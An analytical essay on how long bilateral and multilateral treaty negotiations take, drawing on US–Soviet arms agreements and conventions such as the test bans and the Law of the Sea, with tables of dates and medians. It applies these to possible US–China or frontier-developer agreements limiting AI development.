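# Bilateral and Multilateral Negotiation Speed, and What It Means for Agreements Among the Few Leaders in AI

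## What is being compared, and why does it matter for AI?

A bilateral agreement has two parties, and a multilateral agreement has three or more. Many people believe that two states can settle terms sooner than a hundred can. This now matters more in practice because only a few states and companies lead in advanced AI. If they are right, the leading powers might agree on limits to dangerous AI development well before states could negotiate a global convention.

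"Multilateral" is a loose category. Gamble and Kolb (1980), in *Multilateral Treaties*, complained that most definitions put a treaty with three parties in the same class as a treaty with 160. Of the multilateral treaties they examined, which entered into force between 1946 and 1971, about 70 percent restricted membership by geography, shared interest or both. Another nineteen treaties were open to every state, but only a very few states could realistically take part, usually because the rest lacked the technology. It therefore helps to separate small-group agreements, negotiated by roughly three to thirty states, from large ones, negotiated by more. An AI agreement could be formally open to all states but in practice involve only the few able to build the systems it limits.

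### From proposal to binding rule

An agreement usually passes through five stages. First, a government proposes limits, often after officials and outside experts have worked on the idea for some time. Second, delegations open formal talks on a text. Third, they adopt the text, which fixes its form and content, and their governments sign it. Signature alone often does not bind a state. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a state that signs subject to ratification shows that it is willing to continue and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Fourth, governments ratify the treaty, formally consenting to be bound. The interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. Fifth, the agreement enters into force and becomes legally binding. A bilateral treaty can enter into force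 as soon as the two sides exchange ratifications, while a multilateral treaty commonly has to wait for a fixed number of them, and sometimes for those of particular states.

States can shorten the treaty process. They bring most routine bilateral treaties into force by signature alone. They can also apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, or conclude an agreement through an exchange of diplomatic notes, which governments choose for its speed and sometimes because it avoids a legislative vote.

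These stages give two measures of time. Negotiation time runs from the first formal session on a text to signature or adoption. Time to force runs from signature to the day the agreement becomes binding. The two can differ greatly, as they did for the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the rules on treaties. Its conference first met on 26 March 1968 and adopted the text on 22 May 1969, a negotiation time of just under fourteen months. The convention entered into force on 27 January 1980, more than ten and a half years later. The fourteen months exclude earlier work on the draft, and Gamble and Kolb recount that several competing definitions had been dropped from it long before the conference opened.

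How long a negotiation appears to take depends heavily on which events mark its start and end. Suppose two states negotiate one treaty and a hundred negotiate another, and we count the months from the day a government first proposed each.

| | Two-state treaty | Hundred-state convention |
|---|---|---|
| First formal session | month 48 | month 12 |
| Signature | month 66 | month 48 |
| Entry into force | month 102 | month 60 |
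| Negotiation time | 18 months | 36 months |
| Time to force | 36 months | 12 months |

The two-state treaty takes half as long to negotiate as the convention. But it takes a year and a half longer to get from proposal to signature, and it becomes binding three and a half years after the convention does.

A long wait before formal talks is a plausible assumption. For *Evolution of Treaties*, a study for the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and examined ten arms control treaties. He found that in most cases people had worked on definitions and verification methods for years, sometimes decades, before the official negotiation began. Negotiation time is still the more practical measure, because records usually show when the first session took place but not when the idea arose. But a short negotiation time may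 reflect long preparation as well as quick bargaining, and two powers with private channels can settle much before formal talks begin.

### Which agreements need a legislature's consent

The legal form of an agreement also affects its speed. In international law, a treaty is any written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title. The US uses the word more narrowly, for agreements that go to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators voting must consent before the president can ratify them. The Senate has no deadline. Legis1, a company that sells congressional data, notes in its summary of a May 2026 official report that the Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act, and that treaties may sit there for years or decades.

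Treaties have made up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the era of the Second World War, according to research cited in *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), a report by Congress's nonpartisan research office, the Congressional Research Service. The rest are executive agreements, which bind the United States under international law without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can base one on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. Most rest on statutes that Congress passed in advance, so Congress has consented to that kind of agreement but not to the particular text.

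Security agreements are a harder case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Related Issues Concerning International Security Agreements*, substantial commitments, such as a promise to defend another country, have traditionally taken the form of treaties, while technical matters such as basing rights have not. Section 2573 of the US Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* also bars the government from taking on an obligation to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except through the treaty power or with further legislation from Congress. A binding cap on military AI could well fall under that rule, but it is much less clear from the wording whether a cap on training models at private companies would.

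A political commitment, by contrast, is a public undertaking without legal force. US presidents claim the power to make such commitments without authorization from Congress, and the Supreme Court has never addressed the question. Congress has nevertheless required the president to submit any agreement on Iran's nuclear program for review, whether binding or not. A 2022 amendment also requires the State Department to send Congress the texts of significant non-binding instruments every month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). Instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt. The amendment requires reporting but not Congress's consent, so a political commitment remains the quickest form of agreement open to a president.

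In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises the legislature's powers between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify certain treaties. Under the *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990), these include political treaties such as those of peace and friendship, agreements on territory or extradition, agreements that depart from Chinese law, and agreements whose parties have chosen to require ratification. The State Council, China's central government, approves some lesser agreements and only records others. The law covers treaties and instruments of the same nature, so a political commitment appears to need no vote.

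Besides the formal vote, China requires officials to report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them. This requirement is in regulations that took effect in January 2023, according to *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022), from the state news agency Xinhua. A serious AI agreement with the United States would almost certainly involve such interests. The regulations also set time limits for steps such as submitting a treaty for review, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties*.

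Under Article 10 of the 1990 law, when two parties have different domestic procedures, an agreement enters into force only after both have completed them and notified each other. The slower side would therefore determine when a binding US–China agreement took effect. If the agreement took the form of a US treaty, the slower side would probably be the Senate. A political commitment would avoid the wait, but either government could abandon it without breaking the law. Comparing a quick political commitment between two states with a slow binding convention among many would mix the effect of the number of parties with the effect of legal form.

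### The few-actor argument

The strongest case for a fast AI agreement begins with how few parties train models at or near the best capability of the day. A deal among them would cover most of the activity that anyone wants to limit. A small group also has fewer positions to reconcile, and no distant delegation can delay the text over a point that matters little to the leaders. The parties need not be friends, since Bennett concludes that arms control treaties rest on interests and that trust makes talks smoother but isn't essential. The leaders could also begin with a political commitment, which needs no vote in either legislature, and turn it into binding law later. Similarly, a handful of frontier developers might agree on restraint among themselves sooner than governments could.

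The history of arms control provides some support for this. Bennett finds, contrary to his expectation, that treaties on weapons of mass destruction have tended to do better than treaties on lesser weapons. He attributes this partly to the number of parties, since more parties, many of them short of staff and expertise, create more chances of deadlock. This evidence is suggestive at most, because he chose his ten treaties partly for their ratifications and compliance, which favors successes, and his interviewees were mostly Western. His finding also concerns whether states reach agreement, not how long they take.

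Parts of the same study are less encouraging for AI. States have found it harder to limit dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, because each side struggles to judge what the other intends. Outside the nuclear field, states have mostly agreed to limit weapons that had lost much of their military value. AI is dual-use, and its military value is rising. Agreements are also easier to conclude without a verification system, so an AI agreement might come quickly because it left out the checks that would make it reliable.

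The argument also assumes that the leaders want a deal. Bennett argues that a good proposal has no chance in the wrong geopolitical circumstances, and that governments generally act only after a disaster or under an imminent threat. The number of parties may affect how long talks last, but it is little help in predicting when they will begin. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, but a dialogue is not yet a formal session on a text.

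One reason even a quick deal might not be worth much is diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others through research, cheaper training, released models, copying or theft. A deal between the two leading powers restrains only those two. If a third country matched their capability eighteen months later, the agreement would no longer cover everyone able to cause the harm it was meant to prevent, and both parties would have a reason to leave it because the newcomer would be unrestrained. A fast negotiation is therefore useful only if the two powers' lead lasts well beyond the end of the talks.

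The other reason concerns states that are outside the agreement from the start. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty cannot impose obligations on a third state, meaning one that is not a party to it, without that state's consent. A third state could weaken the deal without training frontier models itself. It could host data centers, sell chips or the machines that make them, or welcome a company that wants to escape the limits. The leading powers could invite it to join, but it might then become a holdout, delaying or refusing in order to win better terms or stay free of limits. According to an account quoted by Gamble and Kolb, the 1951 treaty that set up the European Coal and Steel Community admitted newcomers only after fresh negotiations. An AI agreement that worked the same way would be small and perhaps quick at the start, but would lose some of that speed with each state it had to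 bring in.

### Why months matter

Delay matters in this field because the technology changes while diplomats talk. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single capability index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses a more intuitive measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a given rate of success, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the horizon at 80 percent success was doubling every 4.2 months. If that continued, the horizon would grow about twentyfold during the 18-month negotiation in the invented example and nearly four-hundredfold during the 36-month one, though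 METR warned the same month that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Forecasts of where this leads differ widely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in May 2026 in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, considered a different and very demanding milestone, AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such AI arrives this century, the median expert's date for it was 2050. Talks that opened in January 2027 and lasted 18 months would produce a signed text in July 2028, shortly before Clark's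 date, whereas 36 months of talks would end in January 2030, more than a year after it. Either set of talks would finish some two decades before the institute's median date.

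## How long did US–Soviet arms treaties take?

The nearest precedent for an AI deal between two rival powers is the series of arms agreements the United States made with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, between 1963 and 2010. These agreements took from just over two months to just over nine years to negotiate.

The table covers eleven of these agreements. The United Kingdom was also an original party to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and the last three agreements are between the US and Russia. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, ABM for anti-ballistic missile, INF for Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. "Strategic" weapons are long-range weapons that each country can aim at the other's homeland.

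| Agreement | What it covers | First formal session | Signed | In force | Negotiation time (months) | Time to force (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Emergency link between the capitals | 9 Apr 1963 | 20 June 1963 | 20 June 1963 | 2 | 0 |
| Limited Test Ban (with UK) | Nuclear tests everywhere except underground | 31 Oct 1958 | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 57 | 2 |
| Incidents at Sea | Conduct of warships and aircraft near each other | Oct 1971 | 25 May 1972 | 25 May 1972 | 7–8 | 0 |
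| SALT I and ABM Treaty | Strategic missile launchers; missile defenses | 17 Nov 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | 30 | 4 |
| Threshold Test Ban | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Spring 1974 | 3 July 1974 | 11 Dec 1990 | under 4 | 197 |
| SALT II | Strategic missile launchers and bombers | 21 Nov 1972 | 18 June 1979 | Never | 79 | – |
| INF | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | 30 Nov 1981 | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 72 | 6 |
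| START I | Cuts in strategic weapons, with inspections | 29 June 1982 | 31 July 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | 109 | 40 |
| START II (US–Russian) | Deeper strategic cuts | No clear date | 3 Jan 1993 | Never | – | – |
| Moscow Treaty (US–Russian) | Deployed strategic warheads | No clear date | 24 May 2002 | 1 June 2003 | – | 12 |
| New START (US–Russian) | Lower strategic limits, with inspections | 19 May 2009 | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | 11 | 10 |

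Several of the opening dates are judgment calls. The Limited Test Ban row starts with a three-power conference in Geneva, although the three governments discussed a broader treaty there than the one they eventually signed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) dates the START I negotiations from May 1982, when President Reagan set out his proposal, but the delegations did not formally meet until the end of June. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) dates the first round of naval talks on incidents at sea to 1 October 1971, while the U.S. Naval Institute places it nearer the middle of the month, in the week when the two governments announced President Nixon's visit to Moscow. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives only spring 1974 as the start of the threshold test ban talks, so "under four" months is an upper limit. For SALT II, INF and New START, the table uses the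 opening dates usually given.

START II and the Moscow Treaty have no obvious first negotiating session, because presidents and ministers settled much of their content directly. Leaders signed each treaty less than seven months after a summit at which they announced the main numbers.

### Median and range

Nine of the eleven agreements have a usable opening date. Those nine took between 2 and 109 months to negotiate, with a median of 30 months (SALT I).

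The median is not very reliable, though. Four agreements took less than a year, five took two and a half years or longer, and none fell in between, so moving one agreement across that gap changes the median substantially. If we count the Limited Test Ban from the final Moscow talks of July 1963 instead of from 1958, the median falls to 11 months. It also falls to 11 months if we keep the 1958 start but add START II and the Moscow Treaty, which took under seven months each. With both changes, it is between seven and eight months. The table also leaves out talks that produced no agreement, such as the US–Soviet discussions on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, so it makes bilateral negotiation look somewhat more reliable than it was.

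The nine agreements that took effect did so a median of six months after signature, with times ranging from the same day to more than sixteen years. The other two, SALT II and START II, never entered into force. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended SALT II's chances in the US Senate, which never voted on it, though both sides complied with its provisions until 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The Senate consented to START II in 1996 and both houses of Russia's parliament approved it in April 2000, as NTI records, but Russia declared it void on 14 June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty and more than nine years after START II was signed.

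### Counting from the first proposal

Official and reference histories give a reasonably clear first proposal for four of the agreements, and counting from that proposal makes the time to agreement much longer.

| Agreement | First proposal | First session to signature (months) | First proposal to signature (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Apr 1962 | 2 | 14 |
| Incidents at Sea | Mar 1968 | 7–8 | 50 |
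| SALT I | Jan 1964 or Dec 1966 | 30 | 100 or 65 |
| Limited Test Ban | May 1955 | 57 | 99 |

The median for these four rises from about 19 months to about 58 months if we date the SALT proposal to December 1966. It rises to about 75 months if we date the proposal to January 1964. The range changes from 2–57 months to roughly 14–100 months.

Much of the added time passed before the other side agreed to talk. The United States suggested naval talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted 32 months later, in November 1970. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that the naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions, in a process that lasted more than four years. It attributes their speed to a practical agenda and to keeping politics out of the talks. The negotiators also had a deadline, since the second session took place days before Nixon left for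 the Moscow summit.

The hotline followed a similar course on a smaller scale. In April 1962 the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government, but as one item in a draft treaty on general disarmament. The Soviet Union made a similar offer in July but would not separate it from the rest of its own disarmament program. The Cuban missile crisis came in October. In December a US paper argued that governments could adopt such measures individually, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. Moscow announced its acceptance in early April 1963, and the two chief delegates opened direct talks four days later, according to New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*. By then both governments had approved the idea in principle, and the remaining issues were mostly engineering and cost-sharing: the route of the cable, the exchange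 of teleprinters, and who would pay for each stretch of line.

SALT I has two plausible starting points. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* dates the start to January 1964, when the United States, in a multilateral committee, proposed a verified freeze on strategic nuclear forces. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* dates it to December 1966, when the United States proposed strategic arms talks. According to the entry, the Soviet Union avoided a clear answer until May 1968, by which time it was close to matching the United States in numbers. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the opening of the talks by another year.

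For later treaties the first proposal is harder to identify, because each negotiation grew out of the one before. SALT I was explicitly a stage on the way to further limits, and START II built on START I. Bennett describes arms control as a continuing conversation with individual treaties as components, and on that view a single start date for START II would be rather arbitrary. The choice of start date makes little difference for START I, since counting from Reagan's proposal adds less than two months to a very long negotiation.

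### The Limited Test Ban: years of deadlock, then ten days

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is an especially useful case because the same three governments failed to agree for several years and then agreed in ten days. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* gives the official American history. In May 1955, the Soviet Union proposed ending nuclear tests as part of a comprehensive disarmament plan in a five-country UN subcommittee. It soon advocated a separate test ban, but for the next three years the Western powers would accept a ban only alongside progress on other arms measures.

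In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries proposed policing a full ban on nuclear tests with 170 to 180 control posts on land, ten on ships, and regular and special aircraft flights. Inspectors would also have to visit some sites, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. On 31 October 1958, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union opened a conference in Geneva to turn this plan into a treaty. They met almost continuously for 39 months without finishing a text.

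Verification of underground tests was the main obstacle. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States eventually lowered its demand to seven. The two sides also disagreed about how large an area each inspection could cover, who would sit on the teams, and whether a government could veto the control system's work. In March 1961 Moscow asked to replace the system's single administrator with a council of three that could act only unanimously, a proposal it later dropped. Data from US underground tests showed that the experts' methods for distinguishing explosions from earthquakes worked less well than they had believed, which strengthened the American case for inspections.

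The three powers stopped testing while their diplomats were still negotiating. Their moratorium began in November 1958 and rested on public statements with various caveats. It covered underground tests, which the eventual treaty did not. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. The United States followed within about two weeks. This political commitment took effect years before the treaty, but it lasted less than three years and ended with almost no warning to the other parties.

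The Geneva conference adjourned in January 1962, and the main talks moved to the new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, where they stalled over the Soviet quota of three inspections. The United States and Britain again sought three-power talks, and on 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that they would take place in Moscow. On 2 July, Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, although he had rejected a similar Anglo-American offer the year before. Each side could already monitor those environments from outside the other's territory.

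The Moscow talks opened on 15 July and proceeded with little ceremony. *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, by the lead American negotiator, Harriman, reports that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, suggested doing without a chairman or strict procedures. The delegations went through the drafts article by article. In *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, Harriman and Fisher measured progress against the Anglo-American draft of 27 August 1962. By then a drafting committee had agreed on much of the first article. The negotiators initialed the treaty on 25 July, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The US Senate consented by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October.

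The three nuclear powers negotiated the final test ban in ten days, but they began with a draft that was nearly a year old, and according to the State Department's account, long years of discussion had narrowed their disagreements. The number of parties cannot explain the earlier deadlock, since the same three governments were involved both times. The biggest change was in scope. They left out underground tests, so they no longer had to settle the question of inspections. However, the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, argues that the limited treaty helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine. France and China also refused to sign.

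### START I: nine years with two parties

START I took 109 months to negotiate, even with only two parties. Part of that time was lost when the Soviet Union broke off the talks in November 1983, after the United States began deploying intermediate-range missiles in Europe. In January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed on a new format that covered strategic weapons, intermediate-range forces and missile defense. The Reykjavik summit of 1986 advanced the talks, but the two sides concentrated on strategic weapons only after signing the INF Treaty in December 1987. Excluding the fourteen months between the walkout and the new format, START I still took nearly eight years.

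At least one negotiation continued despite the same bad relations. Talks on adding a fax capability to the hotline began in August 1983 and continued in January and April 1984, while the strategic talks were suspended. The two governments signed the agreement in July 1984. The negotiation took about eleven months, compared with a little over two months for the original link.

The content of START I explains more of the delay than the interruption does. The treaty limited each side to 1,600 delivery vehicles (the missiles and bombers that carry warheads) and 6,000 warheads, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Stating those limits took little space, and the rest of the agreement set out how each side would count the other's weapons and how it would know if the count was wrong. It included protocols on inspections, notifications, and the conversion or destruction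 of weapons, a memorandum of data on each side's forces, and an annex of definitions. NTI calls the result "probably the longest treaty in history." According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, each country could send inspectors to suspect sites at short notice. At some facilities, inspectors were present day and night and could examine every vehicle or container large enough to hide a treaty-limited item.

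START I took 40 months to enter into force after the leaders signed it in July 1991. Three weeks after the signing, Soviet hardliners attempted a coup, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved (PIR Center, *Three Years in the Making*, 2024). This left Soviet strategic weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Under the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, those three states joined Russia and the United States as parties to the treaty, with an obligation to return the weapons to Russia. Russia ratified START I that November, but the five parties did not exchange their ratifications until 25 months later, in Budapest on 5 December 1994 (Arms Control Association, *START I at a Glance*). Because three of the parties joined after the treaty was negotiated, some of the 40 months should be counted as multilateral delay. Much of the rest reflects the Soviet Union's collapse.

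### The Threshold Test Ban: signed at once, in force sixteen years later

In the spring of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to look for further restrictions on nuclear testing. On 3 July they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not enter into force until 11 December 1990, more than 16 years later.

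Neither government ratified the treaty for many years. According to FAS, each announced separately in 1976 that it would respect the 150-kiloton limit in the meantime, so the limit had some effect long before it became binding. Measuring compliance was harder, because each state had to estimate the size of explosions deep underground in the other's country, and small errors matter near the threshold.

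The two sides negotiated new verification terms for the Threshold Test Ban from November 1987 to June 1990. These talks took 31 months, whereas the original treaty had taken less than four. They also ran the Joint Verification Experiments, in which each country's specialists assessed the other's methods of measuring a nuclear explosion. For larger tests, the new protocol let a state use hydrodynamic measurement, which estimates yield from the speed of the shock wave through the surrounding rock. The two rounds of negotiation took nearly three years in total, about as long as SALT I, not counting the more than thirteen years between the two rounds.

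Subject matter can make a large difference to negotiating time even when the numerical limit is the same. The Threshold Test Ban applied to weapon test sites and left explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, to a separate agreement. Talks on that agreement opened in October 1974 and took six sessions over 18 months, according to FAS. It used the same cap of 150 kilotons for individual explosions but also needed rules for groups of explosions. Both treaties entered into force on the same day.

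### Narrow agreements and deep ones

The quickest agreements in the table required little. The hotline agreement limited no weapons. The Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for how ships and aircraft should behave near each other, without limiting the size of either navy. The Threshold Test Ban capped the yield of underground nuclear tests but left how to verify the cap largely unsettled. By contrast, INF and START I required each side to open military sites to the other's inspectors, and they took six and nine years.

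Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, separates the arms limitation treaties that the parties checked mainly with satellites (SALT I and the Moscow Treaty) from those that added declarations and on-site inspections (INF, START I and New START). The satellite-checked treaties were generally faster to negotiate. SALT I took 30 months, and the Moscow Treaty took about six, counted from the summit before it. But the type of verification does not fully explain the timing. SALT II also relied on satellites, yet it took 79 months because the two sides disagreed about which weapons to count and how many to allow. New START included inspections and took 11 months.

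New START was quick partly because its negotiators could reuse START I's definitions and inspection procedures, which the two countries had fifteen years' experience of using. They also dropped one of the more intrusive parts, the continuous monitoring of missile factories. Their deadline was the expiry of START I in December 2009, which they missed by four months. START II and the Moscow Treaty were also quick partly because they could rely on START I, which had taken nine years to negotiate. The Moscow Treaty had almost no verification provisions of its own, but START I's inspections were still in operation when the two presidents signed it.

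Eleven agreements between the same two rivals cannot show how much of the delay came from depth. Narrow agreements may also have been easy because little was at stake, and leaders often signed when a summit was due, whether or not the topic was simple. Still, the test ban and the Threshold Test Ban are fairly good evidence that verification took time. In each case, negotiators moved much faster when they left the hardest verification problem out of the text than when they tried to solve it.

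The United States and China have no shared inspection system on which to build an AI agreement. A promise to notify each other of serious AI incidents would resemble the hotline agreement, and two willing governments might well settle it in months. A verified cap on training would be closer to INF or START I. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and that Washington and Moscow accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before strategic ones. He therefore recommends that governments develop ways to inspect AI chips without exposing secrets, and set up a limited verification system early, with the authority to expand it when political conditions allow. If they begin that work only after signing a cap, they could face a delay like that of the Threshold Test Ban, whose parties opened talks on adequate verification thirteen years after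 signing it.

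## How long did multilateral treaties take, large and small?

The ten multilateral treaties in the table below took a median of about 11 months to negotiate, compared with 30 months for the US–Soviet arms agreements. The multilateral negotiations ranged from less than seven weeks to more than twelve years, and the fastest large ones went ahead without the states that had the most to give up.

Large groups negotiated the first six treaties, and small groups negotiated the last four. Under a consensus rule, any state can block a text by objecting. Where the rules allow votes, a majority (usually two-thirds) can adopt a text despite objections.

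| Agreement | States negotiating | Decision rule | First formal session | Adopted | Signed | In force | Negotiation time (months) | Time to force (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea Convention | Over 160 | Consensus, vote as last resort | 3 Dec 1973 | 30 Apr 1982 | 10 Dec 1982 | 16 Nov 1994 | 101 | 143 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 40 | Consensus | 17 Mar 1980 | 3 Sept 1992 | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | 150 | 52 |
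| Comprehensive Test Ban | 38, later 61 | Consensus, then a UN vote | Jan 1994 | 10 Sept 1996 | 24 Sept 1996 | Never | 32 | – |
| Ottawa landmine treaty | About 90 | Two-thirds vote allowed | Feb 1997 | 18 Sept 1997 | 3 Dec 1997 | 1 Mar 1999 | 7 | 15 |
| Cluster munitions convention | 107 | Two-thirds vote allowed | May 2007 | 30 May 2008 | 3 Dec 2008 | 1 Aug 2010 | 12 | 20 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | About 125 | Vote | 27 Mar 2017 | 7 July 2017 | 20 Sept 2017 | 22 Jan 2021 | 3 | 40 |
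| Washington Naval Treaty | 5 | Unanimity | 12 Nov 1921 | 6 Feb 1922 | 6 Feb 1922 | 17 Aug 1923 | 3 | 18 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 12 | Unanimity | 15 Oct 1959 | 1 Dec 1959 | 1 Dec 1959 | 23 June 1961 | under 2 | 19 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 24 first-day signatories | Consensus in practice | 1 Dec 1986 | 16 Sept 1987 | 16 Sept 1987 | 1 Jan 1989 | 9–10 | 15–16 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 23, later 22 | Consensus | 9 Mar 1989 | 19 Nov 1990 | 19 Nov 1990 | 9 Nov 1992 | 20 | 24 |

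The Chemical Weapons Convention has the least certain starting point. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes "12 years of negotiations," which fits the date FAS's *CWC timeline* gives for the creation of a working group in Geneva, 17 March 1980. But the group's first task was only to define the issues, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Four years later it was given the job of working out a ban, according to the OPCW (2020), the organization that implements the convention. Counting from 1984 instead of 1980 would reduce the 150 months to a little over 100. A former British official, writing for the FCDO (2022), Britain's foreign ministry, counts about twenty years because he includes the discussions and bilateral talks that began after April 1972.

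For the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, the table starts with the first meeting at which governments discussed a draft. The formal diplomatic conferences that finished the texts lasted only 18 and 12 days. The Antarctic figure leaves out about sixty preparatory meetings that the twelve governments held in Washington over the previous sixteen months. Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the first day, but more than fifty states sent delegations to the final conference, so one could reasonably class it as a large negotiation.

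### How much depends on the choice of treaties

| Group | Agreements | Median negotiation time (months) | Range (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian | 9 | 30 | 2–109 |
| Small groups | 4 | 6 | under 2–20 |
| All large negotiations | 6 | 22 | 3–150 |
| Large, in consensus forums | 3 | 101 | 32–150 |
| Large, without the main military powers | 3 | 7 | 3–12 |

The 22-month median for large negotiations describes none of them well. Three took about a year or less, one took 32 months, and two took more than eight years. Counting only the consensus forums would suggest that large negotiations take over three times as long as US–Soviet ones, while counting only the other three would suggest that they take less than a quarter as long.

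Changing the starting points matters less. The median for large negotiations rises by only about a month if we count the landmine and cluster munitions treaties from the conferences that launched them, and the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1984. The small-group median rises more, from 6 months to about 14, if we include the preparatory meetings on Antarctica.

The table also leaves out failed negotiations, some of which lasted many years. NATO and Warsaw Pact states talked in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 about reducing their forces in central Europe and never agreed on a treaty. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that produced the Chemical Weapons Convention, has not completed a treaty since the test ban talks of 1996. In 1995 it agreed to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, but its members have never bargained over a text. Including such cases would make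 the consensus forums look worse, and it would also weaken the good record of small groups, since the Vienna talks involved only 19 states.

Two-party agreements had their clearest advantage after signature. The nine multilateral treaties that took effect did so a median of 20 months after signature, compared with six months for the US–Soviet agreements. None of the multilateral treaties took effect in less than about 15 months, whereas seven of the nine US–Soviet agreements that entered into force did so within about a year. Part of this gap comes from legal form, because the hotline and naval agreements did not need a US Senate vote. But multilateral treaties also need more ratifications before they take effect.

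### Two long consensus negotiations

The Law of the Sea Convention was slow partly because it covered so much. In 1970 the UN General Assembly decided that the oceans' problems were connected and that one conference should consider them together. Treves, in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, describes an agenda running from the width of coastal waters to pollution, scientific research and mining on the deep seabed. After a short procedural session in New York in December 1973, the delegates began substantive work in Caracas in 1974 without a basic draft.

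They also disagreed about where national waters ended. At the start of the conference, 25 states claimed the traditional three nautical miles of territorial sea and 66 claimed twelve, according to a United Nations history (1998). A twelve-mile limit would have put more than 100 straits under the control of coastal states, and the United States and the Soviet Union insisted on free passage for their navies. The compromise, called transit passage, kept the straits open to ships and aircraft, which had to follow international rules and pass through without stopping.

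The conference aimed to settle all issues as a single package and to vote only after exhausting every effort at consensus. Treves explains that a state could then accept an article it disliked because the package as a whole benefited it. This made agreement possible among coastal states, landlocked states, naval powers and mining countries, but it also meant that no issue was fully settled until nearly all the others were. To make progress, delegates worked in small negotiating groups, and from 1975 the committee chairs wrote draft texts on their own responsibility. Much of the bargaining therefore took place among a few interested delegations, which then had to bring the results back to everyone else.

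The United States changed its position on seabed mining after Ronald Reagan became president, and it was one of 4 states that voted against the convention on 30 April 1982, with 130 in favor and 17 abstaining. The convention was to take effect a year after the sixtieth state joined, and Guyana became the sixtieth in November 1993. Industrialized states took part in informal consultations on the mining rules from 1990 to 1994, which produced changes they could accept. Treves credits those changes with making wide membership possible, although the United States still has not joined.

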